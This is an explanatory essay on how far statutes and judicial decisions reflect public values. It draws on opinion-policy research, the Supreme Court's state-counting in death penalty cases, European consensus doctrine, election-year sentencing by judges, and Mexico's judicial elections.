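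Other researchers have measured how often policy matches public opinion using different sets of policies. Matsusaka's *Popular Control of Public Policy* examined ten high-profile issues in all 50 states. A 2024 review of *Dynamic Democracy* (Caughey and Warshaw 2022) reports a match rate of roughly 60% across 72 issue areas. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka 2025) used referendums on 33 state laws to compare individual legislators' votes with the majority in their districts.

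| Study | What it compared with majority opinion | Share that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Lax and Phillips | 39 policies in the states | about 50% |
| Branham and colleagues | 1,779 proposed federal changes (middle-income majority only) | 53% |
| Lax and colleagues | 49 votes in the U.S. Senate | 58% |
| Matsusaka, on policies | 10 issues in the states | 59% |
| *Dynamic Democracy* | 72 issue areas in the states | about 60% |
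| Matsusaka, on legislators | 4,192 votes by state legislators | 66% |

A government that decided by coin toss would match the majority half the time, so these scores are modest. The 53% comes from adding up Branham and colleagues' published counts, treating the failure of an unpopular proposal as a match. By the same counts, a government that adopted every proposal would have matched the middle-income majority 59% of the time. Most of the mismatches were popular changes that failed. Even when majorities of poor, middle-income and rich people all favoured a change, the government adopted it only 40% of the time, as one would expect when so many people and bodies can block a bill.

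State policy matches public opinion better on issues that get a lot of attention. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018) repeats Lax and Phillips's analysis with newer data and finds the same overall gap, but some improvement on seven prominent questions about health care and immigration. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with majority opinion when the majority was large.

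Matsusaka's study of legislators helps explain the mismatches between statutes and public opinion. He found that legislators voted with their district's majority 66% of the time, which is probably lower than the rate for all laws, because every law in the sample had opponents angry enough to force a referendum. Legislators had voted with the majority 80% of the time on laws that voters later upheld, but 49% of the time on laws that voters repealed.

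The legislator's own ideology mattered most. Legislators voted with their district's majority on a law 93% of the time when their ideology agreed with that majority, but only 28% of the time when it didn't. Fear of losing office seems to have made little difference. Legislators in close districts were no more likely to follow their voters than those in safe ones, and legislators barred by term limits from running again behaved much like everyone else.

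Some legislators may misjudge what their voters want, but that can't explain what happened in Alaska in 2000. Less than four years earlier, Alaskans had voted to ban a form of aerial wolf hunting. Legislators overrode the ban by large majorities in both chambers. Voters then repealed the new law, with majorities against it in 29 of the 40 House districts.

In about 89% of the mismatches between legislators and their districts, the legislator was on the same side of politics as the presidential candidate the district chose. The voters had departed from their usual politics on that law, as when a Republican district supports a higher minimum wage. Statutes are therefore likely to look more consistently partisan than the people they govern.

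In *The Opinion-Policy Nexus in Europe and the Role of Political Institutions*, Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov (2019) compared public opinion on specific policies with the law in 31 European democracies, measuring both responsiveness and congruence. They found that policies with more support were much more likely to be in force, and that policy matched majority opinion to a substantial degree. Electoral systems and the division of powers between institutions made little clear difference, which is surprising if opportunities to block legislation are the main reason for the American mismatch.

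### Change over decades

Counting how many laws match public opinion in a single year can't distinguish a law that will never follow opinion from one that is ten years behind. Caughey and Warshaw (2018), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, measured how policy in the American states responded to public opinion from 1936 to 2014. When a state's public became more liberal, its policies tended to become more liberal in later years, especially on social issues. Policies moved only slightly in any one year, but these small changes accumulated into large ones.

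In the Niskanen Center's *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public?* (2023), Warshaw gives the example of the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The expansion was very controversial at first, and many states refused it. As it became more popular, including in Republican states, more of them adopted it, some through their legislatures and some by popular vote. Virginia's legislature adopted it after Democrats gained seats in 2017, although they had not won control.

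Warshaw thinks most responsiveness comes from politicians in office adjusting to the public rather than losing their seats to the other party. Steven Rogers, who studies state legislatures, doubts that state legislators have much reason to adjust. He told the Niskanen Center that only about 11% of voters can name their state representative, and that between 2001 and 2020 about 35% of state legislators faced no challenger in either the primary or the general election. Rogers puts the improvement Caughey and Warshaw found at about three percentage points a decade, starting from policy that matched the majority 59% of the time. At that rate, reaching 80% would take about 70 years.

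Matsusaka's finding that legislators stick to their ideology seems to support Rogers, but his estimates also allow for some adjustment to public opinion. As a district's support for a law rose from 40% to 60%, the chance that an ideologically opposed legislator voted for it rose from about 20% to about 50%. If opinion shifts that far over twenty years, enough reluctant legislators may change sides to pass a bill, even though most of them still vote according to their ideology.

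Responsiveness has also depended on who could vote. The review of *Dynamic Democracy* notes that segregation laws and unequal electoral districts weakened responsiveness in the American South. The gap between white and black southerners' influence on policy closed between the 1960s and 2000, but may have begun to reopen since. Southern states' economic policies are still more conservative than their publics want. Even if southern statutes in 1950 matched the views of white voters, they would have been a poor guide to what black southerners valued.

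### Criminal codes and lay judgements of blame

Most of these polls ask people to judge a policy in general terms, but Robinson and Darley asked them to judge specific cases. In *Justice, Liability, and Blame* (1995), they described an offender's case in a short story and asked whether the offender deserved punishment and how much, on a scale that ran up to life imprisonment and death. Over 18 studies, they compared the answers with the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute that judges, lawyers and professors drafted for the American Law Institute. The institute published it in 1962, and many states have borrowed from it. The comparison measures congruence, but the groups of respondents were small and far from nationally representative.

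Respondents and the code agreed on a good deal. Both treat intentional harm as worse than reckless harm, and reckless harm as worse than carelessness. Both excuse some offenders with severe mental illness. They disagreed about several doctrines:

- Under the code, someone who takes a "substantial step" towards a burglary, such as lying in wait outside the shop, is already guilty of an attempt. The code also punishes most attempts as severely as the completed crime. Respondents generally wanted the burglar to get closer before they would convict him, and they gave him less punishment if he failed.
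- The code treats someone who helps with a crime like the person who commits it. Respondents punished the helper less.
- Like most American law, the code does not require people to rescue a stranger. Respondents would impose a mild punishment on someone who could easily have saved a drowning person and did nothing.
- The code normally expects people in a public place to retreat before using deadly force, if they can do so in complete safety. Respondents were lenient towards people who stood their ground.

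The drafters chose their rule on attempts because they thought that someone who shoots at a neighbour and misses is about as dangerous as someone who hits. This is a professional theory about crime prevention, and mistaking it for public opinion would wrongly suggest that Americans think results hardly matter. Legislators in many states left the rule out when they borrowed from the code, and their laws punish attempts less severely than completed crimes. On this point, the elected legislators' statutes are closer to lay judgement than the experts' code is.

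People agree most about ordinary crimes. In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, Robinson and Kurzban (2007) asked people to rank 24 cases of crimes such as theft, assault and killing by seriousness, and the rankings were nearly the same. People agreed much less about drugs and prostitution. So if a criminal code treats robbery as worse than shoplifting, a reader can be fairly confident that the society does too, but could have guessed that without the code. The reader has more to learn about a society's views on contested offences, but there the code may reflect only one side.

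Voters can also approve a rule and dislike what it does. In 1994, 72% of Californian voters supported a "three strikes" law, under which someone with two serious or violent felonies on their record could get 25 years to life for a third felony of almost any kind. *The Disutility of Injustice* (Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig, 2010) reported that respondents given real cases decided under harsh rules of this sort chose much shorter sentences than the courts had imposed. In 2012, 69% of Californian voters agreed to restrict the law, mostly to people whose third felony was also serious or violent. Someone who read only the 1994 statute would have overestimated how harshly Californians wanted to treat petty thieves.

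### When law changes opinion

A statute may match public opinion because the public came round to it, as with the smoking ban. Researchers had a good chance to study this with same-sex marriage, because American states legalised it at different times and then, on a single day in June 2015, the Supreme Court required the rest to do so.

In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) report an experiment they ran before the ruling. Participants who read that the Court was likely to rule in favour of same-sex marriage gave higher estimates of other Americans' support for it, and expressed more support themselves, than participants who read the opposite. They then surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the decision. After it, people thought Americans in general had become more supportive, but their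 own attitudes had not changed.

The surveys deserve more weight than the experiment on this point because they tracked reactions to an actual ruling. They suggest that law can change what people believe about their society's values well before it changes the values themselves. If so, asking people what "most Americans think" is a poor way to check conclusions about those values drawn from the law, because some people will have based their answers on the law too.

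In *Same-Sex Marriage Legalization Associated with Reduced Implicit and Explicit Antigay Bias*, Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues (2019) found changes in people's own attitudes over a longer period. They used about a million responses, collected over twelve years, from visitors to a website that measures prejudice. Some measures asked people directly how they felt about gay people. Others timed how quickly they paired words and images of gay people with pleasant or unpleasant words. Bias was already falling before states legalised same-sex marriage, and it fell faster afterwards.

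In the 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage themselves before the Supreme Court's ruling in June 2015, antigay bias instead increased after the ruling. One possible explanation, drawn from McAdams's theory, is that residents learn something about their neighbours' views from a local law, but mainly about the views of nine judges from a Supreme Court ruling. People who dislike the ruling may also feel that outsiders have overruled them.

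But states don't legalise things at random. A state may change its law when its residents' views are changing fastest, in which case bias would have fallen faster even without the new law. People also chose to visit the website, and the mix of visitors may have changed. The evidence for backlash is mixed as well. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) found no backlash in experiments or in surveys around the Supreme Court's 2013 cases on same-sex marriage. *Do Laws Shape Attitudes?* (Aksoy, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) found that attitudes to sexual minorities in Europe improved after countries legally recognised same-sex couples.

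Law can also change opinion by giving people what they asked for. Wlezien's "The Public as Thermostat" (1995) reports that when the American government raised spending on defence, fewer people said they wanted it to spend more. They may have thought the government was now spending enough, without having turned against defence. A poll taken after the increase could therefore suggest that the government had ignored the public when it had done what most people wanted.

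### Reading values off statutes

Branham and colleagues published counts of proposed federal policy changes that pollsters in the United States asked about between 1981 and 2002. Middle-income majorities favoured 59% of all the proposals and 69% (405 of 588) of those the government adopted. Learning that a change had passed should therefore make a reader only somewhat more confident that most middle-income people wanted it.

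Failed changes are a worse guide to public opinion than adopted ones. Middle-income majorities had favoured 55% of the failed changes, so anyone who took each failure as a sign of public opposition would be wrong more often than right. The adopted changes also give very little evidence of what poorer people in particular wanted, since only 13 of the 588 had majority support among the poor alone.

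Differences between states' laws are better evidence of public opinion than any one state's law, because state policies respond to opinion more reliably than they match it. Vermont, unlike Alabama, lets doctors help terminally ill patients die. A reader can fairly safely infer that Vermonters favour the practice more than Alabamians do, but not that most Alabamians oppose it. The two publics may also be closer together than their laws are, because Lax and Phillips found state policies more polarised than state electorates.

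An old law may match the public's present values or lag behind them. People may have come to accept a law they would once have voted against, and a reader who infers their present values from it will be right, even though the law helped to create those values. But if opinion has since turned against the law, Caughey and Warshaw's results suggest that legislators may take decades to respond. The reader can't tell from the text of the law which has happened. That requires polls from before and after the law passed, and those polls are better evidence of public values than the statute.

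## Courts that count statutes to find a moral consensus

The U.S. Supreme Court has used statutes as evidence of Americans' values for decades, mostly to decide whom the states may execute. The Eighth Amendment forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), a case about a soldier stripped of his citizenship for wartime desertion, Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the amendment must draw its meaning from "evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society". On this view, a punishment that was acceptable in 1791 can become unconstitutional without anyone amending the Constitution.

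Judges who apply this rule need a way to find out what the standards are, and the Court has often said that they shouldn't just consult their own feelings. In *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), it called legislation the "clearest and most reliable objective evidence of contemporary values". Chief Justice William Rehnquist explained why in his dissent in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), writing that legislatures, unlike courts, exist to respond to the people's will and so to their moral values. The Court also looks at what sentencing juries do. In 1977, when the Court barred the death penalty for raping an adult woman, only Georgia still authorised it, and at least nine in ten Georgia juries had declined to impose it.

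After the count, the justices ask whether they have any reason to disagree with the legislators, because "in the end our own judgment will be brought to bear". Scalia, who thought the amendment still meant what it meant in 1791, rejected the approach. But he argued that justices who claim to have found a consensus should be able to point to one.

### Which states to count

On the same day in 1989, the Court allowed the execution of murderers with an intellectual disability, in *Penry*, and of murderers who were 16 or 17 at the time of the crime, in *Stanford v. Kentucky*. In both cases, the justices thought too few states had banned the practice. The Court reversed *Penry* in *Atkins*, by six votes to three, and *Stanford* in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), by five to four. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), again by five to four, it barred the death penalty for raping a child who survives.

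| Case | Whom the states would execute | States with a death penalty that ruled this out | All states that ruled this out | Did the Court allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Penry* (1989) | Murderers with an intellectual disability | 2 of 36 (6%) | 16 of 50 (32%) | Yes |
| *Stanford* (1989) | Murderers aged 16 or 17 | 12 of 37 (32%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | Yes |
| *Atkins* (2002) | Murderers with an intellectual disability | 18 of 38 (47%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | No |
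| *Roper* (2005) | Murderers aged 16 or 17 | 18 of 38 (47%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | No |
| *Kennedy* (2008) | People who rape a child | 30 of 36 (83%) | 44 of 50 (88%) | No |

In *Atkins* and *Roper*, the states that ruled out the kind of execution at issue were a majority only if the count included the 12 states with no death penalty. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the Court in *Roper*, argued that a state that executes nobody must think execution wrong for juveniles too. Scalia replied that this was like asking the Amish about electric cars, since their opposition wouldn't help anyone compare electric cars with other cars. He added that all 12 states let courts try 16- and 17-year-olds as adults for other crimes.

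Scalia's objection to counting the 12 states without the death penalty is a good one against the conclusion the Court drew. The Court concluded that society regards juveniles as "categorically less culpable than the average criminal", and a state that executes no one has taken no position on whether juveniles are less culpable. If the question were whether Americans accept the execution of a 17-year-old, it would make no sense to leave out the people of those states.

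The Court also had to interpret legislative silence. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted in her *Roper* dissent that 12 of the states that allowed juvenile executions did so only indirectly, through general laws on trying young offenders as adults. Their legislators may never have considered whether a 17-year-old should be executed. In *Atkins* and *Roper*, the Court counted states without a specific law as allowing the execution, but in *Kennedy* it counted them as rejecting it. The difference has a legal basis, since a murder statute covers every murderer unless legislators make an exception, while no court can impose death for rape unless a statute authorises it. But the silence is about equally weak evidence of what people value in all three cases.

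### Trends and polls

Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the majority opinion in *Atkins*, thought the number of states mattered less than "the consistency of the direction of change". Sixteen states had exempted offenders with an intellectual disability in the 13 years since *Penry*, and none had repealed its exemption. Stevens added that laws against crime are far more popular than laws that protect violent criminals. This makes the exemptions better evidence of a consensus, because legislators risked losing support by voting for them.

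Scalia argued that almost any change in the law was bound to restrict these executions, because nearly every state with a death penalty had allowed them. He added that more than half of the 18 exemptions had been law for less than eight years, which he thought too short a time to learn whether they were sensible.

O'Connor had given a stronger warning about trends in 1988. States had been abolishing or restricting the death penalty on and off since 1846, and executions stopped for several years from 1968. A judge looking at those figures in 1972 might have concluded that Americans had rejected the death penalty, but legislators in most states then brought it back. She argued that if the Court had declared a consensus in 1972, legislatures would very likely have been unable to revive the penalty, and the mistake would have become part of the constitution.

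Still, state policies follow changes in opinion more reliably than they match opinion itself, so a series of new laws is decent evidence of which way opinion is moving but much weaker evidence that nearly everyone now agrees. The trend was also less clear in *Roper*, where only five states had stopped allowing juvenile executions since *Stanford*. The majority stressed that no state had moved the other way. O'Connor answered that Missouri and Virginia, which had previously set no minimum age, had since set one of 16 by statute.

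Stevens cited opinion polls as further support in a footnote in *Atkins*. Rehnquist printed the results of 27 of them in an appendix. In each, a majority of between 56% and about 84% gave the answer less favourable to execution. He objected that none of the pollsters had disclosed how they chose their respondents. Most of the polls also asked about people with an intellectual disability in general, so respondents who would allow execution in rare cases could not say so.

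Rehnquist's main objection was that polls should carry no weight until elected representatives act on them. This argument concerns who has the authority to decide, and it gives no reason to think that statutes measure people's values more accurately. In a 2001 Texas poll, 66% opposed executing prisoners with an intellectual disability and 17% supported it. The Texas legislature unanimously passed a ban that year, but the governor vetoed it over what he considered a procedural flaw. A count of statutes therefore put Texas among the states that accepted the practice.

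### The federal law the Court missed

In *Kennedy*, the recent trend favoured the death penalty. Louisiana had made child rape a capital crime in 1995, and Georgia, Montana, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Texas had followed. Legislators in five more states had introduced bills. The majority held that this didn't amount to consistent change. It declined to count bills that had not become law, although in *Atkins* Stevens had mentioned bills that had passed only one house of a legislature.

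Sentencing practice supported the majority more clearly than the legislative trend did. Patrick Kennedy, who had raped his eight-year-old stepdaughter, was one of only two people in the country on death row for child rape, both in Louisiana.

Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the dissent, thought the Court had distorted the count. According to ABA Journal's *5-4 Ruling Bars Death Penalty for Child Rape*, he argued that remarks in the 1977 decision had discouraged states from making child rape a capital crime. That decision concerned an adult victim, but its wording suggested to many legislators that the courts would strike down a death penalty for any rape. If so, some of the 44 states without such a law may have been following the Court's view rather than expressing their own.

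The majority had also stated that no federal law allowed the penalty. A civilian lawyer for the Air Force pointed out on his blog that this was wrong. Congress had amended the military's criminal code in 2006, and under the amended code a military court could impose death for raping a child. JURIST's *Military law could change Supreme Court ruling on death penalty* (2008) reports that the Justice Department admitted it should have told the Court. Louisiana asked for a rehearing. The Court refused in October 2008 and added a footnote stating that the military penalty "does not affect our reasoning or conclusions". In a statement attached to the order, Justice Kennedy argued that allowing the penalty in military courts did not show that it was constitutional for civilians.

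Scalia didn't vote for a rehearing either, but only because he thought the public's views had never mattered to the majority. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite gaffe, Supreme Court won't revisit landmark child-rape ruling* quotes him saying that the new evidence "utterly destroys" the majority's claim to have found a national consensus. He exaggerated, since one more jurisdiction hardly changes the total, but Congress represents the whole country and its vote was recent. The mistake also shows that courts counting statutes can miss relevant laws, since nine justices and the lawyers on both sides had overlooked a two-year-old federal law on the exact question before them.

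### Laws passed to change the count

Since 2023, seven states have passed laws that allow the death penalty for sexually abusing a child who survives. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Crimes Punishable By Death* lists Florida (2023), Tennessee (2024), Idaho, Arkansas and Oklahoma (2025), and Alabama and Mississippi (2026). Florida's legislature declared in its law that the Supreme Court decided *Kennedy* wrongly. Matt Simpson, who sponsored Alabama's law, told AP (2026) that he hoped the Court would get a test case if enough states passed similar laws. A Mississippi legislator credited his state's law to a Trump administration effort to have *Kennedy* overturned, according to Death Penalty Focus' *In brief* (2026).

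All seven laws were in force by October 2026, but *Kennedy* still bound the courts. Florida prosecutors have sought death sentences under the state's new law. The first case ended in February 2024 with a guilty plea and a life sentence, and prosecutors announced another in June 2026, as WFTV's *Prosecutors seek death penalty in Sanford child sex abuse case* (2026) reports. PolitiFact (2026) found early in the year that no such case had reached the Supreme Court.

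Some judges may not wait for the Supreme Court to reconsider a precedent. The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Is Time To Revisit Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2026) quotes Josh Devine, a federal trial judge in Missouri, who reasoned that *Kennedy* depends on current norms and that at least six new state laws show those norms have changed. He concluded that *Kennedy* still permits a death sentence for child rape unless the offender meets a very demanding burden of proof. O'Connor predicted this kind of reasoning in *Roper*, where the Missouri Supreme Court had decided for itself that the consensus had changed since *Stanford*. She warned that if the justices let this pass, lower courts would keep reassessing the Supreme Court's precedents.

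The count has changed since 2008. Oklahoma's new law only widened an older one, so six of the seven states are new to the list. If the states that had such laws in 2008 have kept them, 12 states now authorise the death penalty for child rape. Over the same period, the number of states with any death penalty fell from 36 to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Killing of Charlie Kirk Puts the US Death Penalty in Focus*. That leaves 15 of the 27 (56%) without a death penalty for child rape, down from 83% in 2008. Among all 50 states, the share without one has fallen from 88% to 76%. Both shares are higher than the corresponding ones in *Atkins*, but the trend, which strengthened the case for a consensus in *Atkins*, now counts against one.

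It's hard to know how much these laws reveal about public values. Alabama's senators passed theirs by 33 votes to 1, and many of them no doubt believe that people who rape children deserve to die. But few politicians want to be seen opposing such a bill, and while *Kennedy* stands they can vote for it without expecting an execution. One South Carolina bill would even have postponed any execution until the Court overturned *Kennedy*. The state still has to pay to defend such a law in court, as critics in Alabama complained.

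If Alito was right, the 2008 count understated support for the penalty because legislators expected judges to strike it down. The present count may overstate support because legislators hope to influence judges. In both cases, the count partly reflects what legislators think the Supreme Court will do.

### A European consensus and an Irish one

The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, makes similar comparisons between countries. It gives each state some freedom to settle sensitive questions in its own way, which lawyers call the margin of appreciation. If most member states agree on a question, a state that differs usually gets less of this freedom.

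In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), three women who had travelled from Ireland to England for abortions challenged Irish law, which allowed abortion only to save the woman's life. The court accepted that a substantial majority of member states allowed abortion on broader grounds. About 40 of the 47 would have allowed it for the first woman's reasons. But the judges ruled against her and the second woman by 11 votes to 6. They relied on the "profound moral views" they thought Irish people held about the nature of life, and on women's right to travel abroad for an abortion and to get information and medical care at home. The third woman won because Ireland had no effective procedure to establish whether she qualified for a lawful abortion.

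The six dissenters called this "a real and dangerous new departure". According to Strasbourg Observers (2011), a blog about the court, they said it was the first time the court had disregarded a European consensus because of such moral views. If a national majority's convictions can outweigh the consensus, the rule protects people least in the countries where the majority most firmly opposes them.

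Whether the majority could find a consensus depended on which question it asked. Most member states agreed about when to allow abortion but not about when life begins, and the majority treated the two questions as inseparable. The dissenters objected that the case was about abortion law, on which there was a strong consensus.

The evidence about Irish opinion was also old. The majority relied mainly on a 1983 referendum and saw no proof that views had changed much since, though Irish voters repealed the ban in 2018.

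### Choices that come before the count

Louisiana could have argued, as Ireland did, that its own moral views should prevail. Its legislators presumably had strong moral views about child rape, but the Supreme Court overrode them in the name of a national consensus. The European judges let Ireland's views prevail over those of most of the continent. Neither court could learn from the statutes which society's values to measure.

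In the American cases, judges count states, so Wyoming matters as much as California. Scalia noted in *Atkins* that the 18 states with exemptions had only 44% of the population of all the states with a death penalty. He still favored counting states, because he thought the Eighth Amendment required a consensus of states, like the consensus that had adopted it. But counting people seems more natural if the aim is to discover a people's moral views.

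Even deciding which laws belong together takes some judgement. Eleven of the 18 exemptions in *Atkins* applied only to later crimes or convictions, so those states could still execute prisoners already on death row. New York's exemption did not cover murders in prison, and Kansas's apparently covered only people with a severe disability. Scalia argued that only seven states had condemned all executions of people with intellectual disabilities. States also define intellectual disability differently, and the justices still disagree about how to identify it. In May 2026, they declined to rule in a case about IQ scores that they had heard months before, as Lowrey (2026) reports in *Justices Decline To Rule On Execution IQ Limit Challenge*.

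The Court has never fixed how much agreement makes a consensus. In 1982, it barred the death penalty for accomplices to a robbery who hadn't killed or meant to kill anyone. By Scalia's figures, 78% of death-penalty states already barred this, but the Court still expressed some hesitation. It found 30% too few in a 1987 case and 42% too few for 16-year-olds in *Stanford*, but accepted 47% in *Atkins*.

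With so much left open, the justices' own moral views could easily affect the result. *Atkins* and *Roper* come close to testing this, because the totals were identical and the same nine justices heard both cases. Eight of them voted the same way each time. O'Connor voted to spare offenders with an intellectual disability but not 17-year-olds. She thought the trend was slightly weaker in *Roper*, but she wrote that the count alone could not have decided *Atkins* either. In *Atkins*, she was persuaded by the moral argument that people with an intellectual disability are much less to blame for their crimes, and she didn't think this was true of every 17-year-old.

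## How elected and appointed judges behave when the public has strong views

Voters could not remove Justice O'Connor for her votes in *Atkins* and *Roper*, but most American trial judges are less secure. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, counted 39 states where trial judges had to face voters to keep their posts. Researchers can therefore study how the prospect of an election affects judges' decisions by comparing the same judges early and late in a term, or judges under different systems.

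### Sentencing before an election

Huber and Gordon found that Pennsylvania trial judges gave longer sentences as elections approached, even though a sitting judge there faces only a yes-or-no vote, with no opponent, once every ten years. They examined 22,095 sentences from the 1990s for aggravated assault, rape and robbery. They took account of the crime, the offender's record and the recommended sentence, and in one version compared each judge only with himself or herself. A judge about to face voters set a minimum term roughly three to four months longer than one who had just won a new term. The median minimum term was about a year, so this is an increase of 24 to 37%. Over all the cases, they attribute between 1,818 and 2,705 years of imprisonment to the approach of elections.

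They think judges become harsher because voters hear about only one kind of mistake. If a judge is lenient and the offender commits another crime, the police or the victim's family may take the story to the newspapers. If a sentence is too long, the prisoner complains, but nearly all prisoners complain, and voters can't tell from this which sentences were too long. So even in a liberal county, a judge is safer being too harsh than too lenient.

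Huber and Gordon estimate that even the judges with the most punitive profiles added about two and a half months to sentences. If elections pulled judges towards their voters' views from both sides, the harshest judges should have become milder. The increase was also largest in liberal counties, but if all judges were softer than the public, it should have been largest in conservative ones. Prosecutors' elections can't easily explain the pattern either, because judges in the same county come up for election in different years.

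Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, reach a different conclusion with data from the same state. They find evidence that judges with a reputation for severity become milder before an election, and that lenient ones become harsher. They measured severity by a judge's past sentences, which is more direct than inferring it from age, sex and experience as a prosecutor, as Huber and Gordon did. But a judge who happens to have passed several harsh sentences will probably pass milder ones next even without an election, and it's hard to separate that change from the effect of an election.

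Trial judges in Washington State serve four-year terms, and rivals can run against them. Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, studied 18,447 sentences there for murder, rape, robbery and assault. Sentences at the end of a judge's term were 6.8 months longer than those at the beginning, a difference of about 10% of the average sentence. Much of the increase came from judges going above the range in the state's sentencing guidelines, which they are supposed to do only in unusual cases.

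Berdejó and Yuchtman tested other explanations unusually thoroughly:

- Judges who were about to retire did not become harsher in their last term, although the same judges had done so in earlier terms.
- Sentences for less serious crimes, which interest newspapers less, did not rise.
- Sentences in neighbouring Oregon, which elects judges on a different schedule, did not follow Washington's calendar.
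- Among judges who had no opponent, sentences fell after the July deadline for rivals to enter the race. If the governor's or attorney general's election had caused the rise, it should have lasted until November.

Only 39 of the 456 judges who sought re-election faced a primary opponent, so the mere possibility of one seems to be enough to influence how judges behave.

Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, collected sentencing records from ten states. They confirmed the increase in sentences before elections that other researchers had found in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, but saw little sign of it in six other states that elect judges. The increase tended to be larger where judicial campaigns attracted more donors and challengers. Elections may therefore put little pressure on judges in some states, perhaps because lawyers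 there think it bad form to run against a colleague.

Elections affect prosecutors too. *Prosecutor Politics* (2021) reports that prison admissions rise in years when chief prosecutors face voters, and that this effect shrank between 1986 and 2006 as Americans became less punitive. Prosecutors therefore seem to have been responding to what voters wanted, not just getting tough before elections out of habit.

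None of these researchers can say whether judges are too harsh before elections or too lenient after them. But a robber is no more to blame in an election year, so people who want punishment to follow the public's sense of justice have as much reason to object to the difference as people who want to shield judges from it. It's also doubtful that judges are responding to considered opinion. Huber and Gordon describe an experiment in which nearly everyone who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one. Far fewer did after reading a detailed account of what happened in court.

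### Death sentences on appeal

Equal Justice Initiative's *Elected Judges Uphold More Death Sentences, Study Finds* reports Reuters' finding that state supreme courts reversed 11% of death sentences in 15 states that elect their justices and 26% in seven states that appoint them. The gap is large, but the states also differ in their laws, voters and prosecutors. A prosecutor who seeks death in every possible case will win more weak cases that deserve reversal than one who seeks it only for the worst murders.

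Canes-Wrone, Clark and Kelly (2014), in *Judicial Selection and Death Penalty Decisions*, used more detailed data: 2,078 appeals between 1980 and 2006, with 12,777 votes by individual justices. They estimated public support for the death penalty in each state and year, and allowed for features of the crime such as the murder of a police officer. They found a change after 1986, when Californians voted out Chief Justice Rose Bird and two colleagues following a campaign against their votes in death penalty cases. For the years after that, they found these patterns:

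| How justices keep their seats | How they voted on death sentences |
|---|---|
| Contested elections without party labels | Close to 80% likely to uphold, whether support for the death penalty was modest or overwhelming |
| Contested elections with party labels | Not much better than even odds of upholding at 60% support, rising steeply as support grew |
| Reappointment by a governor or legislature | Rising steeply with support, much as in elections with party labels |
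| Yes-or-no votes, after a commission has proposed names for appointment | More likely to uphold than justices elected with party labels when opinion was fairly evenly divided, though this result is less certain |

Removing party labels from judicial elections can increase the pressure on judges to follow public opinion, although the American Bar Association had long thought that the labels made these elections worse. Canes-Wrone and colleagues suggest why removing them can have this effect. A Democrat who sees an advertisement attacking a Democratic justice may vote for that justice anyway, but without the label, the voter may know only what the advertisement says.

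To check whether different systems only put different people on the bench, the researchers looked at justices who stayed in office while their state changed its system. They estimate that when the public was almost evenly divided, dropping party labels made the same justice about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold a death sentence. But support for the death penalty averaged 75% in their data, and this effect shrank as support grew. Who is on the bench matters too. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's summary, Brace and Boyea (2008) found that in states with elected justices, strong support for the death penalty also leads to more conservative courts.

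These results undermine the idea that appointment by itself protects judges from public opinion. Justices who need a politician's approval for another term follow public opinion about as closely as those who run in partisan elections. Hamilton argued for permanent tenure, which none of the four systems offers. The data also can't show whether public opinion can push judges towards mercy, because no case came from a state where most people opposed the death penalty.

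### Mexico's elected judges

In June 2025, Mexicans voted for about 2,600 judges, including the entire Supreme Court. According to International IDEA's *First judicial elections take place, but voter turnout is low* (2025), Mexico is the only country that elects all its judges. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, president until 2024, proposed the elections after the Supreme Court had ruled against several of his projects. Swissinfo's *Presidente do México propõe adiar eleição de juízes do país para 2028* (2026) reports that he accused the court of corruption and of defending the interests of elites.

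His plan had some democratic backing. *Aprueban reforma judicial de Sheinbaum en México* (Blanco, 2026) recounts that his earlier attempts at reform had failed in Congress and the Supreme Court, so he asked voters to give his party, Morena, the power to carry it out. In 2024, they elected his ally Claudia Sheinbaum president by a wide margin and gave Morena majorities in both houses. Congress then amended the constitution.

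But only about 13% of eligible voters took part in the judicial election, against 61% in the general election a year earlier, according to Mexico News Daily's *Fewer than 1 in 7 Mexicans voted in first-ever judicial elections* (2025). Opposition parties had called for a boycott, and voters had to choose among thousands of candidates. Hugo Aguilar became president of the Supreme Court because he won the most votes. He received 5.9 million, according to Infobae's *Hugo Aguilar designa a Yasmín Esquivel como representante de la Corte* (2026), or roughly 6% of eligible voters. StratNews Global (2025) reports that Sheinbaum called the election "a complete success" because almost 13 million people had used a new right to choose their judges.

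The Organization of American States, which sent observers, was much less impressed. Its mission found that many voters didn't know what they were voting for or who the candidates were, and it criticised the "cheat sheets" that told people whom to choose. *Election observers voice serious concerns about Mexico's contentious judicial elections* (Newsday, 2025) reports that the mission advised other countries in the region not to copy the model. Candidates aligned with Morena swept the Supreme Court seats, according to *Morena Candidates Sweep SCJN Seats in 2025 Mexican Judicial Elections* (Aylo, 2025).

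Other judges have objected too. In October 2026, an international union of judges' associations voted 53 to 13 to expel the body representing Mexico's state high courts because it had endorsed the election of judges. The body said in its defence that the reform came from "popular sovereignty" and that courts had a duty to comply, according to Infobae's *Por qué México sufrió la expulsión internacional de la CONATRIB* (2026). Mexico's association of federal judges celebrated the expulsion, though its members had the most to lose from elections.

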